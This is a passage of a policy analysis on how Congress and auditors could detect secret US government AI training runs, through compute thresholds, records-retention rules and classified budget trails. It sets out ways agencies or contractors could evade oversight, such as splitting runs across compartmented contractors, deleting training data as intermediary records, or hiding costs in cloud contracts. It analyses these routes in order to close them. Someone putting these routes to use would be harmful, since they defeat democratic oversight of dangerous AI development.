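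All three would send information to the NSA, the Treasury and similar bodies. That would help the government find a model that a company was hiding, but it wouldn't help Congress find one that an agency was hiding, because a contractor that secretly trained a model for the NSA could meet the requirement by telling the NSA.

The White House has since obtained another set of promises in a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Its commitments include internal controls during both training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. The auditor could see a training run that no regulator knew about, but the accord is voluntary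 and relies on what the companies choose to disclose.

### What agencies must report about their own training

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, governs AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. Agencies may "develop AI technologies internally" where a commercial product would not meet security or mission needs. The memorandum also calls for officials to plan new high-security AI computing facilities. An agency that wanted to train a large model in secret would therefore have general presidential permission and might eventually have a suitable facility.

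The memorandum's public text does not require agencies to report training runs or the compute they use. Officials had 90 days, until early September, to issue a policy on AI use in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The policy was to be consistent, where appropriate, with guidance that has civilian agencies list their uses of AI. Such a list could easily omit a model still in training. A classified annex, due by the same date, may require agencies to report training, but then only people cleared to read the annex would know if an agency had failed to comply.

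The White House does require an agency to notify two presidential advisers in writing within 30 days when it gives a waiver to a contractor it would otherwise have to drop. It could easily add a similar requirement for any training run above a set size. The information would still stay inside the executive branch, so Congress would need a separate right to see it.

### Bills before Congress

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, again counting later fine-tuning. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce before developing a frontier model. The developer would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of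 the risks of internal use, normally every three months. The registration form would cover the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not its training runs or their size.

The bill would almost certainly not apply to an agency that trained its own model. It covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and an agency funded by Congress has no gross revenue to count toward the $50 million test. But it would cover many contractors. A company that supplied a model under national security secrecy could delay publishing its report on the model, but only if it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time it delivered the model. A civilian official outside the Pentagon would then know about the model, which no current federal rule ensures. The official might not learn about its risks, because the bill, like California's Act, excludes "lawful activity of the Federal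 Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The report would also not be due until delivery, after training had ended.

As introduced, the bill would also have overridden state laws on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force, but the new text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

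The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that the same two members published in June. The draft's main binding requirements fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They would therefore not apply to government agencies either.

In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill about defence contractors. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the reports the bill would require from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was accurate and complete. They would also have to report incidents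 such as the theft of weights within 72 hours. This is the only one of these bills written around government work, and its requirement that the information be complete is a strength. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, which would be the customer for any secret model. An inspector general might later use them as evidence of what the department knew.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

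### Which trigger would catch a secret run

The triggers give very different results for the example run. The table includes two more bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one that covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator offers them to others. The other, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to file yearly environmental reports.

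| Trigger | Source of the trigger | Example run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 2023 order; California; New York; FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Exactly at the limit; any fine-tuning takes it over |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | 10²⁶ | Ten times over |
| Cluster speed of 10²⁰ operations a second | 2023 order | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | Under |
| More than $100 million of computing | AI Kill Switch Act | $140 million, at an assumed $2 a chip-hour | Over, but exempt if kept internal |
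| Site above 50 megawatts | Environmental reporting bill | 42 megawatts | Under |
| Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | Senate bill | Depends on the contract | Uncertain |
| Score on a classified cyber test | Executive Order 14409 | Unknown until someone tests the model | Uncertain |

An operator can avoid the limits on cluster speed and site power by spreading the machines over more buildings, but this doesn't change the total number of operations. To get under a limit on the total, the operator has to make one run look like several. Suppose an agency has one contractor train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and hands the weights to a second, which adds 6 × 10²⁵ more. California's count includes later training, so the total should be 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the model should qualify. But if the two contracts are in separate compartments, each company may know only its own share and could honestly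 report that it stayed below the threshold.

Splitting a run becomes harder as the run grows. If the largest run of mid-2026 used about 25 times as much compute as the example, its operator would need more than 25 such pieces, and each new contractor could leak the secret. A compute threshold therefore works best against a secret attempt to match the leading companies.

A compute threshold works less well against a state content to be a few years behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a few months later it would fall below even the EU's threshold. The FRONTIER Act would tell the Under Secretary to consider such gains in efficiency when reviewing the threshold,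 but would only allow the threshold to be raised. If smaller runs became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

A capability trigger avoids this problem, since a dangerous model would qualify no matter how little compute its training used. De Mooy also notes that a small amount of further training after the main run can change what a model can do without crossing a compute threshold. A capability trigger is much harder to enforce on a secret run, though. An inspector can estimate chip-hours from invoices and an electricity bill without seeing the model, but can't estimate a test score that way. The operator controls access to the model and can decline to test it. The executive order's benchmark also measures only cyber skills, so a model trained to design pathogens could score poorly and still be very dangerous.

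De Mooy recommends using any trigger only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training. This order matters for secret runs because a compute threshold can require the operator to give notice before the run starts. Overseers can then use capability tests to decide how closely to examine the result.

Even that combination could miss the fine-tuning on classified documents that the Pentagon discussed in March, because it adds little compute and might not raise a model's score on a cyber test. A duty to report any training on classified data, whatever its size, would cover it, but none of these public rules and bills includes one.

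## Which training records must be kept, and for how long

The Federal Records Act requires US executive agencies, including the CIA, the NSA and the Pentagon, to keep records of models they train in secret, even though they may have no duty to report the training runs. Overseers often learn of a secret programme years after it ended, and the records they can still read then depend largely on the retention rules.

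### What counts as a record

Under the Act, information in any format, whether a server log or a signed memo, is a federal record if it meets two conditions. First, an agency, or a contractor working for it, must have made or received the information under federal law or in the course of public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be worth preserving, as evidence of what the agency did or for the information it contains. The agency itself judges whether information meets the second condition.

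The definition has no exception for classified records. The National Archives approves the destruction of federal records, including classified ones, and its *Request for Disposition Authority* (2019) has a field for whether a classified version of the request exists. In August 2026 the National Archives posted two CIA schedules titled "Records with 10-year Retention" and "Records with 3-year Retention". An outsider can learn from these titles how long the CIA keeps the records, but not what they are. Special access programmes are not exempt either, because their rules limit who may read a record and don't affect whether the agency must keep it.

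Government records "may not be alienated or destroyed" except under the procedures in the statute, which is reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Procedures for disposal of records exclusive*. In practice, an agency needs a records schedule before it can destroy records. A schedule is an approved rule that sets how long the agency must keep a kind of record. General schedules cover paperwork common to most agencies, and each agency writes its own schedules for the rest. The few exceptions include records that endanger health or property and, in wartime, records held outside the continental United States. The wartime exception could matter for a data centre on an overseas base.

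### What the Archives told agencies in August 2026

On 21 August 2026, the government's acting chief records officer sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Fischer, 2026). Most of it is about office staff who use chatbots, but parts apply to training. The Archives considers algorithms, models and code likely to be records if an agency wrote them or had them written. Copies of agency records used to train AI are likely records too. Commercial software such as ChatGPT is not, unless the agency has modified it so much that "the coding is unique".

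A model that an agency trained from scratch would therefore almost certainly be a record. The Pentagon's March plan to train copies of companies' models on classified documents is a harder case. The copied documents would likely be records. An agency would seem to have a weak argument for excluding the resulting model on the grounds that fine-tuning changes its weights but not its code. The Archives lists models separately from code, and a model trained on classified files is no longer the product the company sells to everyone else.

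Retention rules have a larger gap for purchased data. The Archives says that data is probably not a record if the agency bought it under an agreement to return it to the vendor after training. An agency that wanted to keep no trace of its training data could write that condition into the contract.

The guidance is also weak on logs. The Archives uses "audit trail" to mean an automatic log of what people did in an AI system, such as their questions and the answers they got. An agency may store such a log for all its staff without the log becoming a record. It becomes one if the agency captures it and uses it for official business, such as investigating an employee who may have misused the system. In a covert run, the people who could open an investigation may be the ones hiding the run, so the log might never become a record.

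Training logs differ from chatbot histories because engineers read them every day to decide whether to restart a job, replace a faulty machine or change the data. That is official use from the start, so the better view is that the logs are records whether or not anyone investigates. Agencies' record policies for AI must also make possible "a proper scrutiny by the Congress", and a policy of deleting training logs would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

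Congress could settle the point. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes comprehensively logging the government's AI use and designating the logs as federal records. Forethought is mainly concerned with what agencies do with finished models, so a law based on its proposal would have to mention training as well.

### The gap in the general schedules

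The Archives says that its general schedules do not cover "records related to the training of AI", including data that an agency manages separately solely for training, but it is considering adding them. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* already lists training datasets among the common types of AI record.

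An American rule on how long to keep training records is unlikely before the middle of 2027. According to the National Archives' *GRS Status Updates* (2026), a general schedule takes nine months to a year or more, and none in progress in June dealt with AI training. None of the schedule revisions the Archives posted in November did either.

In principle, the lack of a schedule for training data protects the evidence, because an agency has no authority to destroy the data and must keep all of it until the Archives approves a schedule. But the agency may propose its own schedule, which can be classified and set a short retention period. It might also argue that an existing general schedule already lets it delete the material.

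The most promising argument relies on the rule for intermediary records. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) allows an agency to destroy an intermediary record once the final record exists and the agency no longer needs the earlier one for business. A record qualifies only if it exists solely to create another record and isn't needed to meet legal or financial obligations or to make, evaluate or document decisions.

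The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) includes files created specifically for input into another system among its examples. A set of intelligence reports that an agency copied and cleaned up only to train a model fits that description well. If the trained model counts as the final record, the agency could delete the copies the day training ended.

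The August guidance doesn't seem to rule this out. The Archives names training data as something the general schedules don't cover, but only among the records that remain after it sets aside transitory and intermediary ones. That gap wouldn't include training data that an agency had classed as intermediary.

Overseers can better answer by citing the Archives' statement that the intermediary rule doesn't cover early versions that contain evidence of decisions missing from the final record. Engineers decide which documents to include in the training data, and the weights don't show those decisions. Investigators will also need the data if the finished model reveals an agent's name, to find out which document the name came from. So the agency should at least have to keep an exact list of the data and the reasons for choosing it. Deleting the bulk copies would do little harm if the originals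 stayed in the agency's files.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, raise a similar problem. Engineers make them mainly to restart after a fault, so an agency could call them backups. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) lets agencies destroy a full backup once they have verified the second backup made after it and no longer need the older one to restore the system. If engineers saved the model every three hours, a checkpoint might be kept for only six hours. However, the schedule excludes "system data or content", which fairly describes a model's weights, so this argument is weaker than the one about training data.

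Some agencies instruct staff to delete records that the general schedule only permits them to delete. Transitory records are those an agency needs for only a short time, generally less than 180 days, and not as evidence of decisions. The general schedule lets agencies destroy them when no longer needed. The Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022) adds an instruction to destroy them by the time they are 180 days old. The department includes NNSA, with its new cloud for nuclear weapons data. If its staff classed the example run's job logs as transitory, they would have to delete the first day's logs by 90 days after the run ended.

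### Periods for the other records

The National Archives does have general schedules for most of the paperwork around a run. *General Records Schedule 3.1* (2019) covers the development, operation and auditing of computer systems, and schedule 3.2 covers their security. Suppose an agency finishes the example run on 31 March 2027, closes the engineers' accounts and makes the last payment to its suppliers that day, and replaces the model with a newer one a year later. The table shows when it could first lawfully destroy each kind of record.

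| Record | Minimum period | Earliest destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Captured network traffic | 72 hours | April 2027 |
| Security event logs | 30 months | September 2029 |
| Run reports, workload schedules, machine inventories | 3 years after the project ends | March 2030 |
| Audit and compliance reports | 5 years after the project ends | March 2032 |
| Project plans, risk assessments, test records | 5 years after a newer system replaces this one | March 2033 |
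| Access logs, highly sensitive systems | 6 years after the account closes | March 2033 |
| Access logs, other systems | Until business use ends | Whenever the agency decides |
| The agency's contract and payment files | 6 years after final payment | March 2033 |
| Training data | No general schedule | None, unless the data is intermediary |

Retention periods can vary between agencies. The Washington Headquarters Services' *OSW Records Disposition Schedules* (2026), which apply to the Pentagon's leadership offices, set a retention period of five years instead of three for run reports and similar logs. The National Archives also lets each agency decide which of its systems are sensitive enough for the six-year rule on access logs. Its older *General Records Schedule 24* (2003) was stricter because it listed systems containing classified records as an example of those that needed six years.

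The 30-month retention period for event logs is about to change. It came from a 2021 White House memorandum, which *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) revoked in May. Agencies must now keep security logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, and the National Archives is redrafting its schedule to match. Agencies must also log who opened, changed or destroyed a file, so deleting a checkpoint would leave an entry that an overseer could check. But the new rule exempts national security systems and certain Pentagon and intelligence systems, so it would probably not cover a classified training cluster.

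Shorter retention periods matter more because overseers don't always hear about a run promptly. In the example, a committee that first heard of the run in 2031 could still read the test results and contract files, but the run reports showing how many chip-hours the site used might have been gone for a year.

### Records held by contractors and cloud firms

The general schedules apply only to records held by agencies. The IRS notes in its copy of the schedule for financial records that the schedule covers contract records held by agencies, and that federal purchasing rules govern those held by contractors.

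Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor generally has to keep the records needed to negotiate, administer and audit a contract until three years after final payment. Some types of record have their own periods, and the contractor may use whichever period ends first. For purchase orders, that period is four years from the end of the company's financial year, so a contractor on a ten-year contract could discard the first year's chip orders before the work ended. The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, so an auditor should check the contract's own clauses.

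The regulation also doesn't apply to every deal. The Pentagon made its July 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as "other transactions", a form of contract outside most purchasing rules. For prototype deals of this kind worth more than $5 million, the law normally gives the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, access to records for up to three years after final payment. In practice, what the company keeps depends mostly on the clauses the two sides negotiate.

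Forethought notes that government AI contracts often require the company to retain no data, which can work against an overseer. Security rules also normally let a contractor keep classified material for only two years after a contract ends, unless the agency agrees to a longer period. The agency could then end up with the only copy.

Whether the company's files are federal records depends largely on the contract. According to the National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025), code that a contractor writes may be a federal record, and agencies should determine what deliverables and rights the contract gives them. The status of logs at a cloud provider is even less certain. Under the August guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" information on an outside AI platform unless someone captures it in an agency system and uses it officially.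 The same reasoning could leave a cloud company's machine logs outside the Act, even if an agency rented the machines.

Companies working for themselves have fewer record-keeping duties. California's frontier AI law requires a developer that blacks out part of a published document to keep the full version for five years, but this doesn't apply to a developer that publishes nothing. US export rules require exporters of controlled chips to keep records for five years after the export, any re-export they know of, or the end of the deal, whichever is latest. Even after that, they need permission to destroy a record the government has asked for. The rule doesn't cover ordinary chip sales within the United States, because they aren't exports.

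Europe's period is longer. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who has to keep a model's technical documents for ten years. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets the same period for companies that sign it. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which require companies to keep documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. The ten years start when the model or system goes on the market, so they would never start for a model that a company only used internally.

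### A minimum set for the example run

None of these rules was written for secret training runs, so an agency could comply with all of them and still be unable to show what it did. The following records would let a cleared reviewer reconstruct the example run. The sizes assume a model with a trillion weights.

| Record | What to keep | What it would show | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Signed decisions to start, continue and stop, with the legal authority and source of money | Who knew, and who was responsible | Negligible |
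| Job logs | Start, end, purpose and failures of every job | Whether the jobs add up to 70 million chip-hours | About 1 TB |
| Chip allocation | Serial numbers of all 32,500 chips and the job each was doing, hour by hour | Chips missing from the declared work | Under 0.1 TB |
| Power readings | One reading a second from each chip, and the site's meter | Whether chips were busy when the logs say they were idle | 4 TB |
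| Data lists | Source, version and classification of every document, with copies of the text | What went into the model | 69 TB |
| Checkpoints | Weights every day; everything needed to resume training every week | How the model developed | 362 TB |
| Test results | Questions, answers, scores and the version tested | What officials knew about the risks, and when | About 1 TB |

Checkpoints take up most of the space. Each copy of the weights fills two terabytes (TB). To resume training, engineers also need a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight. These add 12 bytes per weight, which brings a full checkpoint to 14 TB. Over 90 days, daily copies of the weights take up 180 TB and 13 weekly full checkpoints take up 182 TB.

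The size of the data follows from the size of the run. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, where a token is a piece of text about four characters long. Dividing 10²⁶ operations by 6 × 10¹² operations per token gives about 16.7 trillion tokens, or 67 TB of plain text. The list of documents might add another 2 TB. The power readings take up about 4 TB (32,500 chips × 7.78 million seconds × 16 bytes).

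The full set of records comes to roughly 440 TB. At an assumed $50 a terabyte, three copies on hard disks would cost about $66,000, less than 0.05% of the run's estimated computing cost of $140 million. Keeping a full checkpoint every hour, about 30,000 TB, would add only $1.5 million a copy. Accredited storage for classified data costs more, but an agency that could afford the run could hardly cite the price of disks as a reason not to keep the records.

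Security is a more serious objection. The set contains more than a hundred copies of the model at different stages, and a thief would need only one of the late ones. It also gathers the training documents, perhaps from several compartments, in one place. An agency could reduce the danger by encrypting the checkpoints and splitting the key with its inspector general. It could also keep only a list of the classified documents that it already holds elsewhere. It would need to keep the text of web pages, because they change and disappear. A hash commitment, a digital fingerprint lodged with someone outside the project, could later show whether anyone had altered a file.

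The retention period should depend on how long the model is kept. The present rules mostly count from the end of a project or the arrival of a newer system, but people can still run, copy or further train a replaced model years later. A sensible minimum would be to keep the records for as long as the agency or its contractors hold any copy of the model, and for ten years after that.

### When an agency destroys records anyway

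Anyone who wilfully and unlawfully destroys a federal record can go to prison for up to three years, and an official who had custody of it also loses office and may not hold another. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. Agency heads must report unlawful destruction to the Archivist, who heads the National Archives and can ask the Attorney General to act.

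Enforcement has been much weaker. The Archives can't prosecute anyone, and it depends heavily on agencies to report their own failures. *AC 03.2026* (2026), a memo the National Archives sent to records officers in February, reminded them to make sure that an approved schedule covers every record. That reminder won't do much about a programme the records officer may not know exists. Outsiders have little power either. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that private parties can't sue under the Act to recover records that officials wrongly removed. Courts have since allowed some suits over agencies' recordkeeping policies and over failures to ask the Attorney General for help, but those suits can't bring back a file that is already gone.

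Destroying records may have few consequences even when it becomes public. In November 2005, CIA officials destroyed 92 videotapes of detainee interrogations. The agency had destroyed most of its files on MKULTRA, its secret programme of drug experiments, more than 30 years earlier. A special prosecutor investigated the loss of the tapes for almost three years and in 2010 decided not to charge anyone for it.

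An official deciding whether to delete the example run's logs would therefore have little reason to fear prosecution. A second copy held by someone else would be a better safeguard. The agency could give its inspector general a full copy on the day the run ended, which would fit on fifteen 30 TB disks.

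## Following the money through classified budgets

The people who pay for a secret programme often don't run it, so its financial records can survive when its other files don't. For example, officials destroyed the files on the CIA's MKULTRA drug experiments in 1973, but an employee found receipts from the programme four years later.

### Seven boxes of receipts

Under MKULTRA, which ran from 1953 to 1964, the CIA paid for research on drugs, hypnosis and other ways to influence behaviour. Some of the people who took the drugs didn't know it. In 1953 Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, died in a fall from a New York hotel window about a week after unknowingly taking LSD at a meeting the CIA had called. A 1963 report by the CIA's inspector general led the CIA to end the project. The inspector general also noted that staff kept no records of how they planned and approved the tests.

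Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, had the MKULTRA files destroyed in January 1973, and Senate committees investigating in 1975 could find nobody who remembered the details. *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification*, the record of a 1977 Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing, contains the CIA's account of what searchers had missed in 1975. They had looked through the files of every branch that seemed likely to hold MKULTRA papers, but skipped the retired records of the Budget and Fiscal Section because the branch that ran the project normally kept the finance papers for sensitive work in the project's own file.

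In 1970, the Budget and Fiscal Section sent seven boxes of MKULTRA papers to a records centre outside Washington as part of its own holdings, and nobody could later explain why. Because the boxes were misfiled, the officials destroying files in 1973 missed them, and so did the searchers in 1975. In March 1977 Frank Laubinger, a CIA employee answering Freedom of Information Act requests, found them by going through every list of the branch's stored records.

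The boxes held perhaps 8,000 pages, mostly approvals for advances of money, vouchers and accounts. The CIA used them to identify 149 subprojects, 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities. Senate staff already had access to a report that mentioned a $375,000 CIA contribution to the building fund of a private medical institution. The finance papers showed that the CIA had sent the money through an intermediary so that it looked like a private gift, which the federal government then matched. The institution did not know where the money came from.

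The papers contained much less information about the research. CIA staff could not work out the purpose of three subprojects. Three more funded unspecified work with an Army unit. That money went through MKULTRA because normal channels "would require more written or oral justification than appeared desirable for security reasons". If the operator of the example run deleted its logs, an overseer might similarly be able to learn the supplier, dates and amounts from the surviving invoices, but little or nothing about the training data.

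Knowing how the CIA had paid for MKULTRA helped Laubinger find records of its successor, MKSEARCH, because he reasoned that the agency would have funded both in much the same way. On 15 August 1977, 12 days after the Senate hearing, he found MKSEARCH's finance folders among the budget records at the branch's headquarters, according to the CIA's *Statement of Director of Central Intelligence* (1977).

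At the August hearing, Senator Daniel Inouye asked whether authorised members of Congress had learned of MKULTRA through the budget. The CIA's witnesses didn't know and had no records either way. The finance papers helped investigators 13 years after the project ended, but there was no sign that the budget process had alerted anyone while it was running.

### How a secret payment moves

Suppose an intelligence agency rents computing from a cloud company for the example run. The payment goes through seven steps, and each normally leaves a document.

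| Step | What an overseer could match to the run | What secrecy removes |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation: Congress grants money by law | A rise in the agency's budget | The agency's own total, which is usually secret |
| Classified annex: committees set out amounts by programme | A line for AI chips or cloud computing | Access for anyone not cleared to read it |
| Allotment: the agency divides the money among its offices | Which office received extra money, and when | The public record of classified amounts |
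| Contract: the agency orders machines or computing time | Supplier, quantity, price and dates | The entry in public contract databases; sometimes the agency's name |
| Invoice: the supplier asks for payment | 32,500 chips, or about 23 million chip-hours a month | A clear description of what the agency bought |
| Disbursement: the government pays | Payee, amount and date | The real recipient, if a front company takes the money |
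| Audit: accountants test the records | Payments without support; machines missing from the books | Some or all of the published detail |

The second step matters legally. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), for example, leaves the amounts for individual programmes to a classified schedule. Under the National Security Act, an agency can generally spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has approved the money for that activity or the agency has told the intelligence committees about a change. An agency that hid the example run in a line called "cloud services" might therefore break the law, but a committee would find out only if it asked what the services were.

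The invoice is usually the most useful document because it can include a quantity, such as 70 million chip-hours. To test whether an agency's declarations are complete, the auditor should start with the invoices and match them to the declared runs.

### What the government has to publish

The US Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money from time to time. William Richardson, a taxpayer, argued that the CIA's secret budget violated this clause. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he had no right to sue, because any injury he had suffered was shared by every other taxpayer. The Court never decided how much detail the clause requires, and its reasoning would bar most citizens from suing to find out, so in practice enforcement is up to Congress.

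For decades Congress mostly accepted secrecy about intelligence spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* (2007), neither Congress nor the executive branch had regularly published its full extent. Later in 2007 Congress required the government to disclose one total a year for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and much of the work of the other intelligence agencies. The Pentagon publishes a separate total for military intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the requested amount for the National Intelligence Program as $81.9 billion, but the public can't see how the agencies would divide it.

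Accounting rules also let agencies alter the financial statements they publish. Statement 56, issued by the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board in 2018 to cover classified activities, lets an agency move amounts between lines if its overall results stay the same. The agency may also leave a unit out of its own accounts and include it in another agency's, even if this changes the totals. The board can allow further changes through classified interpretations.

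Agencies must print a notice that the standards permit such changes, whether or not they have made any. A reader who finds no AI chips in an agency's published accounts therefore can't tell whether the agency has none or has listed them elsewhere. The standard doesn't excuse an agency from keeping accurate internal books, so a cleared auditor should ask for those.

Some payments are poorly documented even inside the agency. The CIA Act of 1949 lets the director account for confidential spending with a signed certificate instead of receipts, and such spending is called unvouchered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) may normally examine unvouchered spending to check that it was lawful and that the payment took place. However, the statute that grants this power also preserves the CIA's special authority and lets the President exempt sensitive intelligence transactions. GAO could not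 use this power to find out whether an exempt payment of $140 million had gone to a cloud company.

### What the example run would cost

Nvidia does not publish a price list for its data-centre chips, and rental rates change with demand. The estimates below assume that each H100 costs $45,000, including its share of the server and network, that construction costs $11 million per megawatt, and that electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour. They also assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour, as earlier, or $4 if chips are scarce or the premises must be accredited.

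| How the agency gets the computing | Calculation | Cost | Share of $81.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the machines | 32,500 × $45,000 | $1.46 billion | 1.8% |
| Buys the machines and builds the site | As above, plus 42 × $11 million | $1.92 billion | 2.3% |
| Rents at $2 | 70 million × $2 | $140 million | 0.17% |
| Rents at $4 | 70 million × $4 | $280 million | 0.34% |
| Uses machines it already has | 91,000 × $80 of electricity | $7 million | 0.009% |

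Buying costs about ten times as much as renting because the agency pays upfront for machines that could last for years. If they last four years, the run uses only 6% of their working life. The purchase would also create more records. The agency would have to justify a large new item to the committees, enter the machines in its property records and find a building with enough power. A senator's staff could notice any of these steps.

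An agency with a large cloud contract could order more computing under it, using buildings and chips that appear in the cloud company's property records instead of its own. The extra spending might look like a quarter of heavier use, particularly if the bill combined training with storage and ordinary office software. The company would still have its own record of the order.

Borrowing computing power could leave even fewer records. One agency might use another's machines and settle the cost through a transfer between government accounts, so no chip seller or cloud company would send a bill. A contractor could also train a model on its own chips and charge for the finished service. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which studied AI buying at four federal agencies, found that some purchases already work this way, with the vendor supplying AI capabilities and outputs on an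 ongoing basis. An auditor could tell almost nothing from a monthly fee for a model's answers about how many chip-hours went into training it.

OpenAI's proposal for a "strategic compute" reserve would make spending still harder to interpret. OpenAI wants the government to secure computing power in advance, and compares the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. If the government paid a fixed fee for reserved chips, the bill could be the same whether the chips sat idle or trained a secret model. Besides the bill, overseers would need records of how agencies used the reserve.

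### Money Congress has already granted

An agency may not need to ask for new money. In the 1990s, for example, managers at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, let funds accumulate when contractors spent more slowly than planned (Associated Press, 1995). The government founded the agency in 1960 but did not acknowledge it until 1992, so few outsiders could ask about its accounts before then.

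A congressional aide put the unspent money at up to $1.7 billion in September 1995, and the agency's new financial manager later put it at about $4 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a CIA inquiry had found nothing illegal, and that Senate investigators were closely examining for the first time accounting that Congress had previously accepted. The agency's director and deputy director lost their jobs in February 1996. Lewthwaite's *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office* reported that members of Congress were by then calling the money a slush fund. In April, President Clinton's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on the Intelligence Community Budget* (1996) reported on action to reduce the balances.

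Renting the computing for the example run would have used about 8% of a $1.7 billion reserve. An overseer who read only new budget requests would have missed it. Following the balance from year to year is a better check. If an agency starts a year with $1 billion, receives $6 billion and reports payments of $5.5 billion, it should finish with $1.5 billion. If it has only $1.36 billion, someone has to explain the missing $140 million. This works only if the committee receives all four figures and can check them against records from outside the agency.

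Spending on AI chips is now growing fast enough that a training run could be hidden within it. On 22 May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for the intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Part of the money was for infrastructure to support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a great deal of power. Congress still had to approve the request, but officials were already moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing sooner.

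Officials described the chips as a way to test and use the latest commercial models, which older classified systems could not run. They did not mention training. But a chip bought to run a model can usually train one too, so a budget line for "AI chips" doesn't show whether the chips will be used for training. At the prices assumed here, $9 billion would buy and house about 150,000 H100s, enough to finish the example run in about 19 days. The $800 million alone would rent enough computing for more than five such runs.

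Congress's intelligence committees could hardly miss the $9 billion plan, because it makes up 11% of the published programme total. They could much more easily miss a single training run within it. Before 2020, $140 million for AI chips would have stood out in almost any agency's budget, but it would be less than 2% of this plan. A committee that approves the money therefore also needs regular figures on how the chips are used.

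### What auditors can find

The Pentagon failed its ninth consecutive audit in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters report, says that 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which summarises a Breaking Defense report, gives 12, with more results expected by February 2027. The Reuters figure probably includes units whose results were still pending. The pending units include two intelligence agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

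IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* explains that the department failed its audit because auditors couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether its accounts were reliable. That doesn't mean someone stole the money, but it is a serious weakness for an overseer looking for a hidden training run, because an unexplained payment is hard to spot among many others with poor records.

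Property records can be just as poor. *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* (Noury, 2025) reports that the department left a worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter off its books and could not reliably show which parts existed or what they were worth. Contractors hold many of those parts, as they might hold government-owned chips in a private data centre. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that the Pentagon's list of AI chips is complete.

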